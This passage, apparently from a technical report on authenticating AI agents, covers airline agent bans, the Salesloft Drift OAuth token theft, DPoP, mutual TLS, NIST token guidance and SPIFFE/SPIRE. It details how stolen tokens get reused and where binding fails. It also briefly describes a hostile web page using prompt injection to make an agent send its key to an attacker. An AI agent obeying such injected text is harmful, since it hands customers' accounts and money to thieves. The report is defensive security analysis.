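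United Airlines' new rules of 11 November run into this difficulty. According to Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*, the airline's website terms now require written permission for any software that searches, books or manages travel on the site with full or partial autonomy, even if a person approves each step. The terms exempt search engines, assistive technology and ordinary browsers, but not agents built into browsers. United says it will cancel agents' bookings without notice, unless they were made before 11 November. It doesn't yet work with any outside agent.

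Press accounts differ on how far the ban extends. *United Is Banning AI Agents From Booking Flights* (Small, 2026) reports that agents may still browse United's site to compare fares. But Search Engine Journal describes terms that require permission for searches too, and United's FAQ allows AI research only if the tool stays off United's site and app.

In a statement quoted in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, United warns that customers who share their login details with an outside assistant may expose sensitive information. The airline also argues that automated check-in could break federal rules, since passengers must confirm that their bags contain nothing prohibited. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, gave a commercial reason too, saying he didn't want "to create another middleman".

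None of the documents that Search Engine Journal examined explains how United will detect an agent. If United gave an operator permission, it could accept that operator's signatures and reject all others. If an agent ran in a customer's own browser, logged in with her password from her home IP address, the airline would have little except its behaviour to judge it by. The threat of a cancelled ticket may deter the customer from using an agent more than any technical check would.

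Other companies have made different choices. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* reports that Southwest has let customers search for its flights in ChatGPT since 6 October, though they pay on Southwest's own site. CNA's *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform* notes that Amazon has blocked Meta's agent Muse, while Walmart has partnered with it. These policies affect few purchases so far. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* reports that agents ordered 500 meals and four rides out of the 320 million trips and deliveries Uber handled during the week of Halloween.

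Delta told US media that it supports certain interactions with AI assistants if it can properly authenticate them, according to news.at's *United Airlines verbietet Buchungen durch KI-Agenten und droht mit Stornierung*. Shaikh's *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents* reports a Bloomberg interview in which Bastian, Delta's chief executive, said that the airline can identify agents when they approach, but also said, "We understand who Lisa is, not who Lisa's agent is."

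According to that account, Delta can tell that a visitor is an agent and which customer it acts for, but not which agent it is. Web Bot Auth would identify the operator but not the customer. An airline that checked both Lisa's login and the operator's signature would know whom the agent acted for and which company ran it, but not which instance sent the request.

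## Stolen tokens used from another machine: the Salesloft Drift theft

Anyone who finds the random string that opens the customer's airline account can use it. In August 2025, attackers exploited the same weakness in tokens held for Drift, an AI chat agent from Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, a service that stores records of their customers, sales and support requests. A company approves this connection once, and Drift then holds an OAuth token that gives it access to the company's Salesforce data without anyone logging in again.

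According to Salesloft, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the attackers had access from March to June 2025 to its account on GitHub, where it kept its source code. They downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are scripts that GitHub runs automatically. In the same months they explored the Salesloft and Drift application environments. They then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' integrations. According to SecurityWeek, Salesloft denied that a weakness in Drift had made the theft possible. But CyberScoop noted that Salesloft hadn't explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account.

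Google's threat intelligence group tracks the attackers as UNC6395. Its report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the theft of Salesforce data from 8 August to at least 18 August. On 9 August, the attackers also used tokens from a second integration, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. At first, Salesloft indicated that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

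Google's group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News also reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that the breach affected them. The true total probably lies between these numbers, because some of the potentially affected organisations may not have been exposed and some affected companies may not have come forward.

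### What Salesforce's servers received

The attackers sent Salesforce genuine tokens that it had issued for an application its customers had approved. CyberInsider describes the credentials as valid, and Larsen and colleagues found no vulnerability in the core Salesforce platform. A server that checked only whether a token was valid and what it permitted would have accepted them.

The attackers first counted each company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then exported the records. In one query they requested the names, email addresses and phone numbers of the 20 active users who had logged in most recently, and in another, up to 10,000 support cases. Afterwards they searched the exported data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google's group concluded that the attackers' main aim was to collect such credentials. If someone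 had pasted a key into a support case, it could give the attackers access to another system.

The requests did come from different addresses than Drift's. Of the 20 suspicious addresses Google lists, 18 are exit points of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. The other two belong to the cloud companies DigitalOcean and Amazon. Google also lists four User-Agent strings, such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", which help investigators only because the attackers didn't copy Drift's.

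The attackers deleted their query jobs, but the logs survived. Larsen and colleagues advise customers to look for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user", the account under which Drift's queries appear, and to ask Salesforce for the exact queries. An investigator could use these records to find out which data the attackers requested, when, and from which address. The token identified Drift, so if the attackers had sent their queries through Drift's own servers, it would have been much harder to separate them from Drift's normal work.

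### Why a copy was enough

A bearer token contains nothing that ties it to the machine it was issued to. It can limit what its holder does, and Drift's tokens may have done so, but the attackers had the same permissions as Drift.

Short token lifetimes alone wouldn't necessarily have helped. OAuth uses an access token, which a program presents to read data, and a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. The Hacker News reported that the attackers stole both. If a thief can use the refresh token, he can replace a one-hour access token each time it expires.

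The same weakness is common among other agents. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on identity for agents, attributes it partly to convenience, since giving an agent a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a prototype working. People then leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 45.6% for organisations running agents on shared keys. It comes from a survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing connections between programs and so has a commercial interest in the problem, as did the sponsors of the surveys discussed earlier. A shared key also makes a theft harder to investigate, because even its legitimate users look alike in the logs.

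### DPoP: a signature with every request

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties a token to a private key, so a copied token is useless without the key. The IETF published it as RFC 9449 in September 2023. Suppose the airline replaces its random string with a DPoP token.

The travel company's software first creates a pair of keys on the machine that runs instance 48213. It then asks the airline's authorisation server for a token, and includes a short signed message, called a proof, that contains the public key. The server checks the signature and the customer's permission. It issues a token that contains a hash of the public key, a fingerprint that no other key will match in practice. The contents of the token might look like this, with shortened values:

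```
{
  "iss": "https://login.airline.example",
  "sub": "customer-7731",
  "aud": "https://api.airline.example",
  "exp": 1790003600,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "Kx82..." }
}
```

The first four lines give the issuer, the customer's account, the service that should accept the token (its "audience") and the expiry time. The last line gives the hash of the key. The authorisation server signs the whole token, so a thief can't replace this hash with the hash of his own key.

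To change the flight, the software sends the token with a new proof, which it signs with the private key. The proof's header contains the public key, and its body contains these fields:

```
{
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://api.airline.example/bookings/change",
  "iat": 1790000120,
  "jti": "b7-4419-c2",
  "ath": "Tq05...",
  "nonce": "n-66310"
}
```

The signed proof contains the request's method, its address without query parameters, the time of signing, a unique number for this proof, a hash of the token, and a nonce supplied by the airline's server. If the software doesn't yet have a nonce, the server refuses its first request and sends a nonce with the refusal. The software then signs a new proof that includes the nonce and tries again.

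A DPoP server may accept the same nonce in several proofs for a short period, so the nonce shows that a proof is recent but not that it is unused. The server can detect a repeated proof by remembering the unique numbers it has seen.

When the request arrives, the airline's server makes five checks:

1. The public key in the proof verifies the proof's signature.
2. The method and address in the proof match those of the request.
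3. The time is recent, and the nonce is one that the server currently accepts.
4. The hash of the token in the proof matches the token that came with it.
5. The hash of the public key matches the one inside the token.

Now a thief copies the token from a log file and tries to use it from his own computer. The table shows his options.

| What he sends with the token | Why the server refuses |
|---|---|
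| No proof | A token that contains a key hash needs one |
| A proof signed with his own key | The hash of his key differs from the hash in the token (check 5) |
| A proof that contains the agent's public key | Without the private key he can't produce a matching signature (check 1) |
| An old proof, copied from the same log | The time or the nonce is out of date (check 3) |
| A copied proof that is still fresh | The server has already seen its unique number, if it keeps a record |

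The last case is the weakest, because the standard lets servers keep such a record but doesn't require it. Without one, the thief can reuse a fresh proof for as long as the server accepts it as recent, which should be seconds or minutes. The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, so a quick thief could send a different flight number and a larger sum to the same address, as he could with most of the Web Bot Auth signatures described earlier.

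DPoP proves that the sender of a request holds the key for which the authorisation server issued the token. Unlike Web Bot Auth, it doesn't need a public directory or an operator's name, and the airline may be the only party that recognises the key. If the travel company creates a separate key for each instance, the airline can also use the key's hash to tell the instances apart in its logs.

### Mutual TLS: a certificate for the whole connection

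The IETF's older method, published as RFC 8705 in February 2020, uses the encrypted connection instead of a separate proof. In an ordinary TLS connection, only the airline's server shows a certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. In mutual TLS, the visitor does this too.

The travel company's software connects to the airline's authorisation server in this way and requests a token. The server puts a hash of the software's certificate into the token. When the software later connects to the booking service, it presents the same certificate and signs part of the exchange that opens the connection. The booking service compares the certificate's hash with the one in the token and refuses the request if they differ.

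A thief who presents the stolen token over his own connection fails this comparison if he uses his own certificate. He can copy the agent's certificate, which isn't secret, but he can't produce the signature needed to open the connection with it. Mutual TLS also has no per-request proof that he could capture and attach to another request. It protects the request body over that connection, which DPoP alone doesn't.

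Binding tokens to certificates is more awkward to run, however. Where a gateway decrypts the traffic, it has to pass the client's certificate to the program that checks the token. If that program also accepts certificate information from other sources, an attacker can falsely claim to have presented the right certificate. Replacing a certificate also means obtaining new tokens, because those tied to the old one no longer match. DPoP avoids the gateway problem because its proof travels inside the request, but every request needs its own signature, and replacing a DPoP key still means obtaining new tokens.

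### How an attacker can still get through

Both methods assume that the thief has the token but not the private key. If the software stores both in the same file, a thief who copies the file can make requests that pass every check in the list. Storing the key in a chip from which it can't be copied prevents this.

Even a key that never leaves the machine doesn't help against an attacker who controls the machine. He can have the agent's own software sign his requests, and the airline receives correct proofs from the usual address. With brief access, he could also prepare proofs dated in the future to use after he loses access. A server can prevent this by requiring fresh nonces, which he can't know in advance. But while he controls the machine, he can obtain nonces as easily as the agent can. Prompt injection, as described earlier, can have a similar result without any break-in.

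The method also fails if the service doesn't enforce it. A server that doesn't support DPoP may ignore the key hash and accept the token as an ordinary bearer token. RFC 9449 requires a server that supports both kinds of token to reject a DPoP token that arrives without a proof. An operator might relax this rule while older programs still need access, but a thief could then use a stolen token without a proof too.

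Refresh tokens have a less obvious gap. If a program has its own login credentials at the authorisation server, as a company's server software usually does, RFC 9449 relies on those credentials to protect the refresh token and doesn't bind it to the DPoP key. If the credentials are a password, a thief who steals both the password and the refresh token can supply his own public key and get a new access token bound to it, which will pass every later check. The program can close this gap by logging in with a private key instead, provided the thief can't copy that key too.

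### What NIST recommends

*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) is the public draft of NIST's guidance IR 8587, released on 22 December 2025. NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA released the final version on 15 September 2026 (NIST, 2026). Both versions are addressed to federal agencies and the cloud companies that serve them.

The draft recommends that access tokens last no more than an hour. It requires every token to name its audience, and services to reject tokens meant for a different audience. It lists proof of possession, including mutual TLS, as one of several extra protections, along with revocation, detection of stolen tokens, and registration of devices or IP addresses. Cloud companies "should" offer these and customers "should" use them where possible, which in the draft means they are preferred but not mandatory.

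For software that gets access without a human user, Galluzzo and Regenscheid also recommend that refresh tokens come with device registration and a way to detect theft, and with proof of possession where possible. They suggest allowing access only from known networks, and they advise against granting access solely because a token is valid, without considering the context in which someone presents it. In the Drift case, that context included connections from Tor that used a sales chat agent's tokens.

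The final version mostly changes the advice on signing keys, which issuers use to sign tokens. MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines* reports that NIST received nearly 250 comments and made this part less prescriptive. For example, the draft required dedicated security hardware for signing in high-impact systems. According to Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, the final version also accepts other ways of isolating signing. It recommends using a signing key for no more than 90 days in such systems.

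Much of this advice concerns forgery. NIST's main example is an attack in which foreign actors used a stolen signing key to create tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. DPoP wouldn't have stopped them, because anyone who can sign tokens can include the hash of their own key in one. In the Drift case, by contrast, the tokens were genuine. Biometric Update reports that the final version asks services to check a token's signing key, issuer, audience and validity period, but a stolen token can pass all four checks.

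The final version does cover the reuse of stolen tokens, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026). It recommends that organisations apply its protections to AI agents, but leaves agents' wider identity problems to later guidance. It mainly covers tokens signed with a private key, so a random string like the airline's falls largely outside its scope. The guidance is voluntary unless a policy or agreement makes it mandatory, according to Biometric Update.

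### How much binding would have stopped in 2025

This is an analysis of the published facts, not a finding by Google or Salesloft. Binding Drift's tokens to keys wouldn't have kept the attackers out of the GitHub account or the AWS environment in the first months of the attack, or stopped them from copying the tokens. It could have helped from 8 August, when they began to use those tokens from elsewhere. Salesforce would have refused the requests from Tor if it had required proof of possession of the key with each request and the attackers hadn't obtained the keys.

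It is hard to judge whether the attackers would have obtained the keys. Drift's software worked unattended for hundreds of companies, so it would have needed constant access to any key it used. If Salesloft had stored the keys next to the tokens, the attackers would probably have taken both. If it had used a separate service that signed requests but never released a key, the attackers would have had to keep getting signatures from that service throughout the theft. Someone with enough control over the AWS environment could have done this, but it would have left traces in Salesloft's own systems, and Salesloft could have ended the theft by shutting the attackers out. With bearer tokens, the attackers could copy them and use them from anywhere until someone revoked them.

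The refresh tokens would also have needed to be bound to a key. Otherwise, if Drift logged in to Salesforce with a password stored in the same environment, the attackers could have exchanged the refresh tokens for access tokens bound to their own keys. Each connected service would also have had to enforce binding itself, since binding a Salesforce token to a key does not protect an unbound Google Workspace token.

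An earlier warning might have been as valuable as the refusals. A valid token that arrives with the wrong key is strong evidence of theft, whereas a valid bearer token from a new address may only mean that a company has moved its servers. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens 12 days after the first known misuse and two days after the last date Google gave for it. If Salesforce had monitored and reported failed proofs, the two companies might have acted on the first day.

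Salesforce could have achieved part of this much more simply by accepting Drift's tokens only from Drift's own IP addresses. It would then have refused requests from the 18 Tor addresses on Google's list, and probably from the other two. This restriction suits a service that runs on a few known servers, but it is less useful for an agent on a customer's laptop, whose address changes when the customer travels. It also fails against an attacker who sends requests from inside the operator's network.

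None of these measures could have protected the AWS keys and passwords in the support cases once the attackers had exported them. Binding might also have made the investigation harder if the attackers had copied the private keys and imitated Drift's network address. Salesforce's logs would then have contained a valid proof for every stolen record, and an investigator might have concluded that Drift's own software had requested the data.

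## Short-lived identities for running software: SPIFFE and the IETF agent draft

Binding a token to a key helps only if the software has a safe way to get the key. Administrators often copy a key or password into a configuration file, where an intruder like the one in Drift's cloud environment can find it months later. Moving the password to a vault doesn't solve the problem, because the software then needs another password to open the vault.

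SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a set of open specifications that eliminates that first password. Trusted software on each machine examines any process that requests an identity and gives it a key and a certificate that soon expire. SPIRE, described in SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, is one implementation of the specifications. A running piece of software that needs an identity is called a workload. In their IETF draft, Kasselman and colleagues treat an AI agent as a workload that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools until something ends the job.

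### Names and documents

A trust domain is a set of workloads whose identities one authority signs. The travel company could run one called travelco.example and give its rebooking agent this SPIFFE ID:

```
spiffe://travelco.example/agent/rebooking
```

A SPIFFE ID starts with the trust domain, followed by a path that the company chooses. Software proves its SPIFFE ID with an SVID, or SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document, because the ID alone is not proof. SVIDs come in three formats.

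| Format | What it is | What a thief can do with a copy, without the private key |
|---|---|---|
| X.509-SVID | A certificate for the workload's public key | Nothing |
| WIT-SVID | A signed token that contains the workload's public key | Nothing, if the relying party demands proof of possession |
| JWT-SVID | A signed bearer token | Use it until it expires |

A relying party checks an SVID with the domain's trust bundle, which contains the certificates of the signing authority.

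### How one agent process gets its certificate

SPIRE consists of two programs. The SPIRE Server signs SVIDs and stores the rules for issuing them. A SPIRE Agent, which is not an AI agent, runs on every machine that has workloads.

Suppose the travel company runs its rebooking agent on a server rented from AWS. An administrator first adds a registration entry to the SPIRE Server. In simplified form, it looks like this:

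```
SPIFFE ID:  spiffe://travelco.example/agent/rebooking
Parent ID:  spiffe://travelco.example/node/12
Selectors:  unix:uid:1001
            unix:path:/opt/travelco/rebooking
```

The parent ID names the machine. The selectors are properties that a process must have to receive this identity. Here it must run under user account 1001, from the program file at that path. The rest happens without an administrator:

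1. The SPIRE Server creates a signing certificate and the trust bundle. A company that already has a certificate authority can use that instead.
2. The SPIRE Agent starts on machine 12 and gets an identity document from AWS, which states which virtual machine it is running on.
3. It sends this document to the SPIRE Server over an encrypted connection. It recognises the server by a bundle of certificates that the company installed beforehand.
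4. The SPIRE Server validates the document with AWS. It can also ask AWS for further facts about the machine, such as its tags. It then issues the SPIRE Agent an SVID of its own.
5. The SPIRE Agent reconnects with mutual TLS and downloads the registration entries that apply to its machine.
6. For each entry, it creates a key pair and asks the SPIRE Server to sign a certificate. It keeps the results in a cache.
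7. Only now does it open the Workload API, a local socket through which processes on the machine can request an identity.
8. The rebooking agent starts and connects to the socket. It presents no password.
9. The SPIRE Agent asks the operating system's kernel which process is calling, and looks up that process's user account and program file.
10. Both match the selectors, so the SPIRE Agent hands over the certificate from its cache, along with the private key.

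Steps 2 to 4 are node attestation, which identifies the machine, and step 9 is workload attestation, which identifies the process. The *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts the project, describes the same two levels.

The evidence of a machine's identity varies in strength. Azure, Google Cloud and Kubernetes (a system for running software across many machines) can provide evidence for their machines much as AWS does. A company can also identify a machine by a key in its security chip. If no platform can identify the machine, an administrator can give the SPIRE Agent a join token, a secret that works once. The token shows only that someone gave it to whatever machine presented it.

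Because the SPIRE Server sends each machine only its own entries, an attacker who takes over one machine can't request certificates for workloads registered elsewhere. But an administrator can write a single entry that covers every machine with a certain tag, and an attacker who breaks into any of them can then get that identity.

### Why another process on the same server is refused

Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in a web server that also runs on machine 12, under account 1002. The attacker starts a script that connects to the same socket and requests an identity. Claiming to be the rebooking agent won't help, because the SPIRE Agent gets its facts from the kernel, not the caller. It finds account 1002 and a different program file. No registration entry matches, so the script gets no certificate. Copying the rebooking program and running it under account 1002 fails for the same reason.

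The protection depends on how narrow the selectors are. If the administrator had specified only the user account, any program running under account 1001 would pass. Many AI agents run shell commands, normally under their own account, so a hostile web page could cause an agent to run a command that fetches the certificate and key from the socket and sends them to the attacker. A selector for the program path would block this command, since it runs from a different file. But if the agent is a Python script, the kernel reports the path of the Python interpreter, and any other Python script under that account passes too.

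Version 03 of the IETF draft forbids giving the language model access to credentials. A company can break that rule by accident, for example through the selectors described above. Songbo Bu (2026), in *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*, a message to the working group's mailing list, suggests an arrangement that would prevent this, in which a separate component holds the keys, receives a narrowly defined request from the model's side, and can refuse it. On machine 12, that component could run under its own account and be the only program with a registration entry. A manipulated model could still request a wrong booking through the component, but it couldn't obtain the key.

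An attacker with full administrative control of the machine can defeat workload attestation by reading keys from memory or by starting a process with whatever account and path the entry requires.

### How long a stolen certificate works

SPIRE renews certificates automatically, so they can expire much sooner than those an administrator has to replace by hand. Kasselman and colleagues require every credential to expire and recommend a short lifetime, but they don't say how short, so each company has to weigh the trade-offs and choose its own.

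Suppose a thief copies a certificate and its private key at a random moment. If the software uses each certificate until it expires, the thief can use the stolen one for half its lifetime on average, or 30 minutes for a one-hour certificate. But software that waits until the last second to renew fails as soon as one renewal is late, so it has to renew earlier. If it renews halfway through each certificate's lifetime, the certificate in use is between 0 and 30 minutes old, or 15 minutes on average, so the thief has an average of 45 minutes left.

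If agents renew their certificates halfway through a lifetime of L seconds, a stolen certificate stays valid for ¾L on average. N agents need N ÷ (L/2) new certificates per second. For 10,000 agents and one-hour certificates, this is 10,000 ÷ 1,800, or about 5.6 per second.

| Lifetime | Average time left for a thief | New certificates per second for 10,000 agents | Time until the first agents fail in an outage |
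|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 18 hours | 0.23 | 12 hours |
| 1 hour | 45 minutes | 5.6 | 30 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 3 minutes 45 seconds | 67 | 2 minutes 30 seconds |

The third column assumes that each agent has its own certificate. SPIRE caches one certificate per registration entry on each machine, so 10,000 copies of an agent that share one entry and run on 100 machines need only 100 certificates. With a one-hour lifetime, the server signs one every 18 seconds.

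A thief can't renew a stolen certificate after leaving the machine, because renewal goes through the SPIRE Agent on that machine. The attackers in the Drift theft, by contrast, could renew their access because they also had refresh tokens. Short lifetimes don't stop a thief who stays on machine 12, since he can collect each new certificate as it arrives.

A thief may also gain time by exchanging the certificate for an access token. Agents often use their SVID to log in to a service's authorisation server, which gives them an access token with its own expiry time. Carleton gives the limit for the grants in his draft as the remaining life of the grant plus the life of any access token already issued. With his sample grant of 300 seconds and a one-hour access token, that is at most 65 minutes. Carleton also forbids refresh tokens, so the thief can't extend this.

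### Outages, clocks and revocation

Kasselman and colleagues write that short-lived credentials remove the risk of downtime from expired credentials. Short-lived credentials do prevent the outages that occur when an administrator forgets to renew a yearly certificate, but if the SPIRE Server stays down, every certificate in the trust domain will expire. With one-hour certificates, the first agents fail 30 minutes after the server stops, half have failed after 45, and none work after an hour. Encryption Consulting, a consultancy, warns that an outage appears as authentication failures in all the workloads that depend on SPIRE. An operator may therefore first look for the fault in the wrong place.

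A process that restarts on machine 12 during the outage can still get the cached certificate until it expires, but a new machine can't join. If all 10,000 agents need new certificates at once after the outage, a server that can sign 67 a second needs two and a half minutes to issue them, and one that can sign only 5.6 a second needs half an hour. Companies usually run several SPIRE Servers for this reason, but if they all fail, a five-minute lifetime leaves almost no time for a person to intervene.

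Very short lifetimes also require accurate clocks. If the airline's clock is three minutes fast, an agent that replaces its one-hour certificate every 30 minutes is unaffected. But if the agent replaces a five-minute certificate every two and a half minutes, the airline refuses it a fifth of the time, because each certificate appears expired for the last 30 seconds of its use. If the clock is three minutes slow, the agent replaces each five-minute certificate before the airline's clock reaches its start time, so the airline refuses all of them unless the issuer backdates the start. A slow clock also lets a thief use a stolen certificate for three minutes after it expires.

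An administrator withdraws an agent's identity by deleting its registration entry, which stops renewal. Kasselman and colleagues present combining short lifetimes with renewal as an alternative to revocation, in which an issuer publicly cancels a credential before it expires. For an agent that is spending a customer's money, even five minutes may be too long to wait for a credential to expire. The draft therefore describes security signals, which are messages that report events such as a revoked session or a possible token theft. Services may subscribe to these signals, and those that do must act on them without undue delay. The airline can also block the SPIFFE ID itself, which takes effect at once but stops every copy of the agent that shares the ID.

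These signals don't cover an agent's permanent retirement. Carleton notes that an authorisation server still has no way to learn that an identifier will never return, and that related identity systems have the same gap.

### What the IETF draft recommends

People at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta wrote the draft. They aim to show how existing standards fit together, because they see agent developers reinventing them. The draft defines no new protocol. The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group has adopted it, and is writing standards for the same kind of identity as SPIFFE.

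Under the draft, every agent has exactly one identifier, which must be unique within its trust domain and can be a SPIFFE ID. The identifier stays the same for as long as the workload identity exists, even when keys and certificates are replaced, and audit records depend on this stability.

Kasselman and colleagues favour mutual TLS for the agent's proof when the agent connects directly to the service. They suggest signing each request when a gateway decrypts the traffic on the way. One signing method, the Workload Proof Token, works much like a DPoP proof but has its own expiry time. Another uses the same HTTP Message Signatures as Web Bot Auth but requires the agent to sign more of the request, including the HTTP method, the path and a digest of the body. This prevents a thief from attaching a captured signature to a different payment, which is possible with Web Bot Auth's minimal version.

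However, the draft also permits JWT-SVIDs, the bearer tokens in the first table, even though it requires a cryptographic binding between agent and identifier. A company can therefore follow the draft and still issue credentials that work for anyone who holds them.

When an agent acts for a customer, it also needs her permission. She logs in at the airline's authorisation server and approves the access, and the agent then authenticates with its own short-lived credential instead of a stored password. The access token it receives names both parties:

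```
{
  "client_id": "spiffe://travelco.example/agent/rebooking",
  "sub": "customer-7731",
  "aud": "https://api.airline.example"
}
```

The "client_id" identifies the agent and "sub" identifies the customer. An airline that recorded both would know who Lisa is and which agent she uses. Delta's chief executive said his airline did not know this.

The draft requires tamper-evident logs. Each event must include the agent's identifier, the user it acted for, the resource, the requested action, the decision, the time and a number that links related requests. The log must also record any risk assessment behind the decision, and any later revocation and its cause. An investigator with such a log from the airline could show that a holder of the rebooking agent's credential changed a customer's flight at 14:05. To find the machine, she would also need the certificate's serial number or key fingerprint,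 and SPIRE's records of which machine received the certificate.

The certificate doesn't show what the agent had read by then. SPIRE checks the account and program file, neither of which changes when a hostile page hijacks the model, so the next renewal succeeds as usual. Kasselman and colleagues say that renewal keeps an agent's authorisation in line with current conditions, but this is true only of conditions the issuer checks. In a review dated 3 June 2026, which Bu reproduces, Yaron Sheffer suggested attaching fresh evidence to individual messages in high-risk cases. This would detect a change of software sooner, but it wouldn't detect that the model had been hijacked.

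### Four versions from March to July

The draft changed considerably in four months.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | March 2026 | First version, with a separate section on attestation |
| 01 | March 2026 | An author from OpenAI joins; the text explains which parts of a request a signature can leave unprotected |
| 02 | 1 June 2026 | "Posture assessment" replaces the attestation section; a section on the agent's "mission" appears; an author from Okta joins |
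| 03 | 6 July 2026 | The language model must not have access to credentials; the text identifies JWT-SVIDs as bearer credentials |

The largest change is to attestation. In version 00, Kasselman and colleagues called attestation the "identity-proofing mechanism" for agents, comparable to the checks on a person who opens an account. From version 02 on, they describe assessing various signals when credentials are issued, and require no particular mechanism or form of evidence. The practical difference may be small, since even version 00 counted an operator's plain assertion as possible evidence. In either version, a relying party can't tell from the credential's format how carefully the issuer checked the agent.

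The ban on giving credentials to the model came a month after Sheffer asked for it in his review. Several of his other requests had no visible effect on version 03. He asked for guidance on when a workload identity is enough and when a service should also require an OAuth token, and suggested using the identity alone for calls within one trust domain without delegation. He also pointed out that the draft covers how credentials are issued and renewed but not how they end, and that an investigator may need to look up an agent's identifier long after the company has retired it. Version 03 still covers only initial issue and renewal, and doesn't specify who should keep a register of old identifiers or for how long.

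Other omissions are deliberate. The draft leaves the format of access policies to each deployment, which Sheffer doubted would work across companies. It also doesn't explain how to turn a mission such as "get me home by Friday" into a list of permissions. It acknowledges that asking the user for approval mid-task may need new specifications.

At an early meeting, Kasselman and colleagues were asking which IETF group should take the draft. WIMSE has since adopted it as draft-ietf-wimse-aims, but some of the standards the draft relies on are unfinished. According to the IETF's minutes of the group's July 2026 session, the people writing its credential format hoped to finish before the next meeting, in San Francisco.

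### One name for many copies

A SPIFFE ID names a workload, and several copies of a workload may share it. If the travel company runs the rebooking agent on ten servers with the same selectors, all ten copies receive `spiffe://travelco.example/agent/rebooking`. One process may also serve hundreds of customers at once in separate chats. In Chan and colleagues' terms, each chat is a separate instance, but SPIRE identifies only the process.

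The airline can use the certificates to tell machine 12 from machine 13, because each SPIRE Agent creates its own keys and each key has a different fingerprint. But two copies on machine 12 that match the same entry get the same certificate from the cache, so nobody outside can tell them apart.

With SPIFFE, the company could also give each instance its own identity by starting it in a separate process under a separate account and registering a path such as `/agent/rebooking/48213` for it. This requires one registration entry per instance and many more signatures, and the company can no longer run many chats in one process. Retiring so many identities also makes it harder to follow an agent through the logs, a problem that per-task identities share.

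Carleton's grants, described earlier, let the platform name each agent without registering it anywhere else. He argues that companies don't issue a credential per agent in practice, because the employee who creates an agent usually has no authority to set up its access elsewhere. They use one shared credential instead, so the service can't tell which agent took an action. Under his scheme it can, but it has to trust the platform to name the agent correctly, because the scheme excludes attestation of the running software and the agents hold no keys of their own. An agent may also last for months and serve a whole team, so one identifier may still cover many conversations.

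### Agents on machines the issuer doesn't control

SPIRE's evidence comes from the cloud platform and the kernel, so anyone who relies on it must trust the people who run both. South raised this dependence on control of the infrastructure in a 2025 white paper for the OpenID Foundation. A customer who runs an agent on her own laptop can change what the laptop's kernel reports, so the travel company has no reason to accept that evidence.

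Sheffer raised the same difficulty for companies that rent agents from a vendor and combine them. These companies may not be able to attest the agents, give them credentials or control when their identities end. He called workload identity a good fit for software that an organisation builds and runs itself, but a much worse fit for an "agent marketplace". Version 03 doesn't discuss this case.

The usual reply is that the vendor can attest its own agents. It runs a SPIRE Server for its own trust domain and gives customers the trust bundle, which they use to verify its SVIDs. This works between companies with a contract, but the certificate then proves only that the vendor's server approved the agent. The customer can't check the vendor's selectors or know who has administrative access to its machines. For the laptop, the owner's control is still the obstacle to attestation, and only evidence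 from hardware she can't alter could overcome it.

### Agents that live for seconds

An agent may start, look up one fare and stop within ten seconds, so waiting several seconds for a certificate would be impractical. SPIRE avoids most of this delay because the SPIRE Agent obtains the certificate (step 6) before the workload asks for it (step 8). The new process waits only for a call to a local socket and a check of its properties. SPIFFE's guide gives no timings, but neither the call nor the check uses the network unless a company's selectors require information from elsewhere.

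This works only if the registration entry exists in advance. If the travel company creates an entry for instance 48213 when it starts, the SPIRE Agent has to fetch the entry, create a key and send it for signing. Signing takes very little time on a modern processor. The wait depends mostly on how soon the SPIRE Agent next contacts the server, and a five-second delay would take up half of a ten-second task. A company that wants both speed and separate names could register a pool of identities beforehand and assign one to each new instance. It would then have to record which instance used which identity and when, because the certificate alone would no longer show this.

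## Tying an identity to one device or one running copy

Even a complete record of which instance holds which identity becomes wrong when someone copies an instance. An agent's program, memory, name and private key are all data, so an administrator can duplicate them on a second machine by copying the disk. If the travel company restores a backup of instance 48213 while the original is still running, both copies will have the same memory of the customer and sign with the same key, so both will pass the airline's checks.

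A partial copy is less dangerous. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that agents from the same release can share a model, in which case a hash of its weights can't tell them apart. But someone who copies only the model doesn't obtain another agent's private key. One defence is therefore to keep the key in hardware that won't release it. Another is to make the agent prove something about its current state, such as what it remembers of a conversation.

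### How a chip proves that it holds a key

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, or a protected part of a computer's firmware, that creates and uses private keys without releasing them. Software sends it a message and gets back a signature, and someone who copies the disk doesn't get the key.

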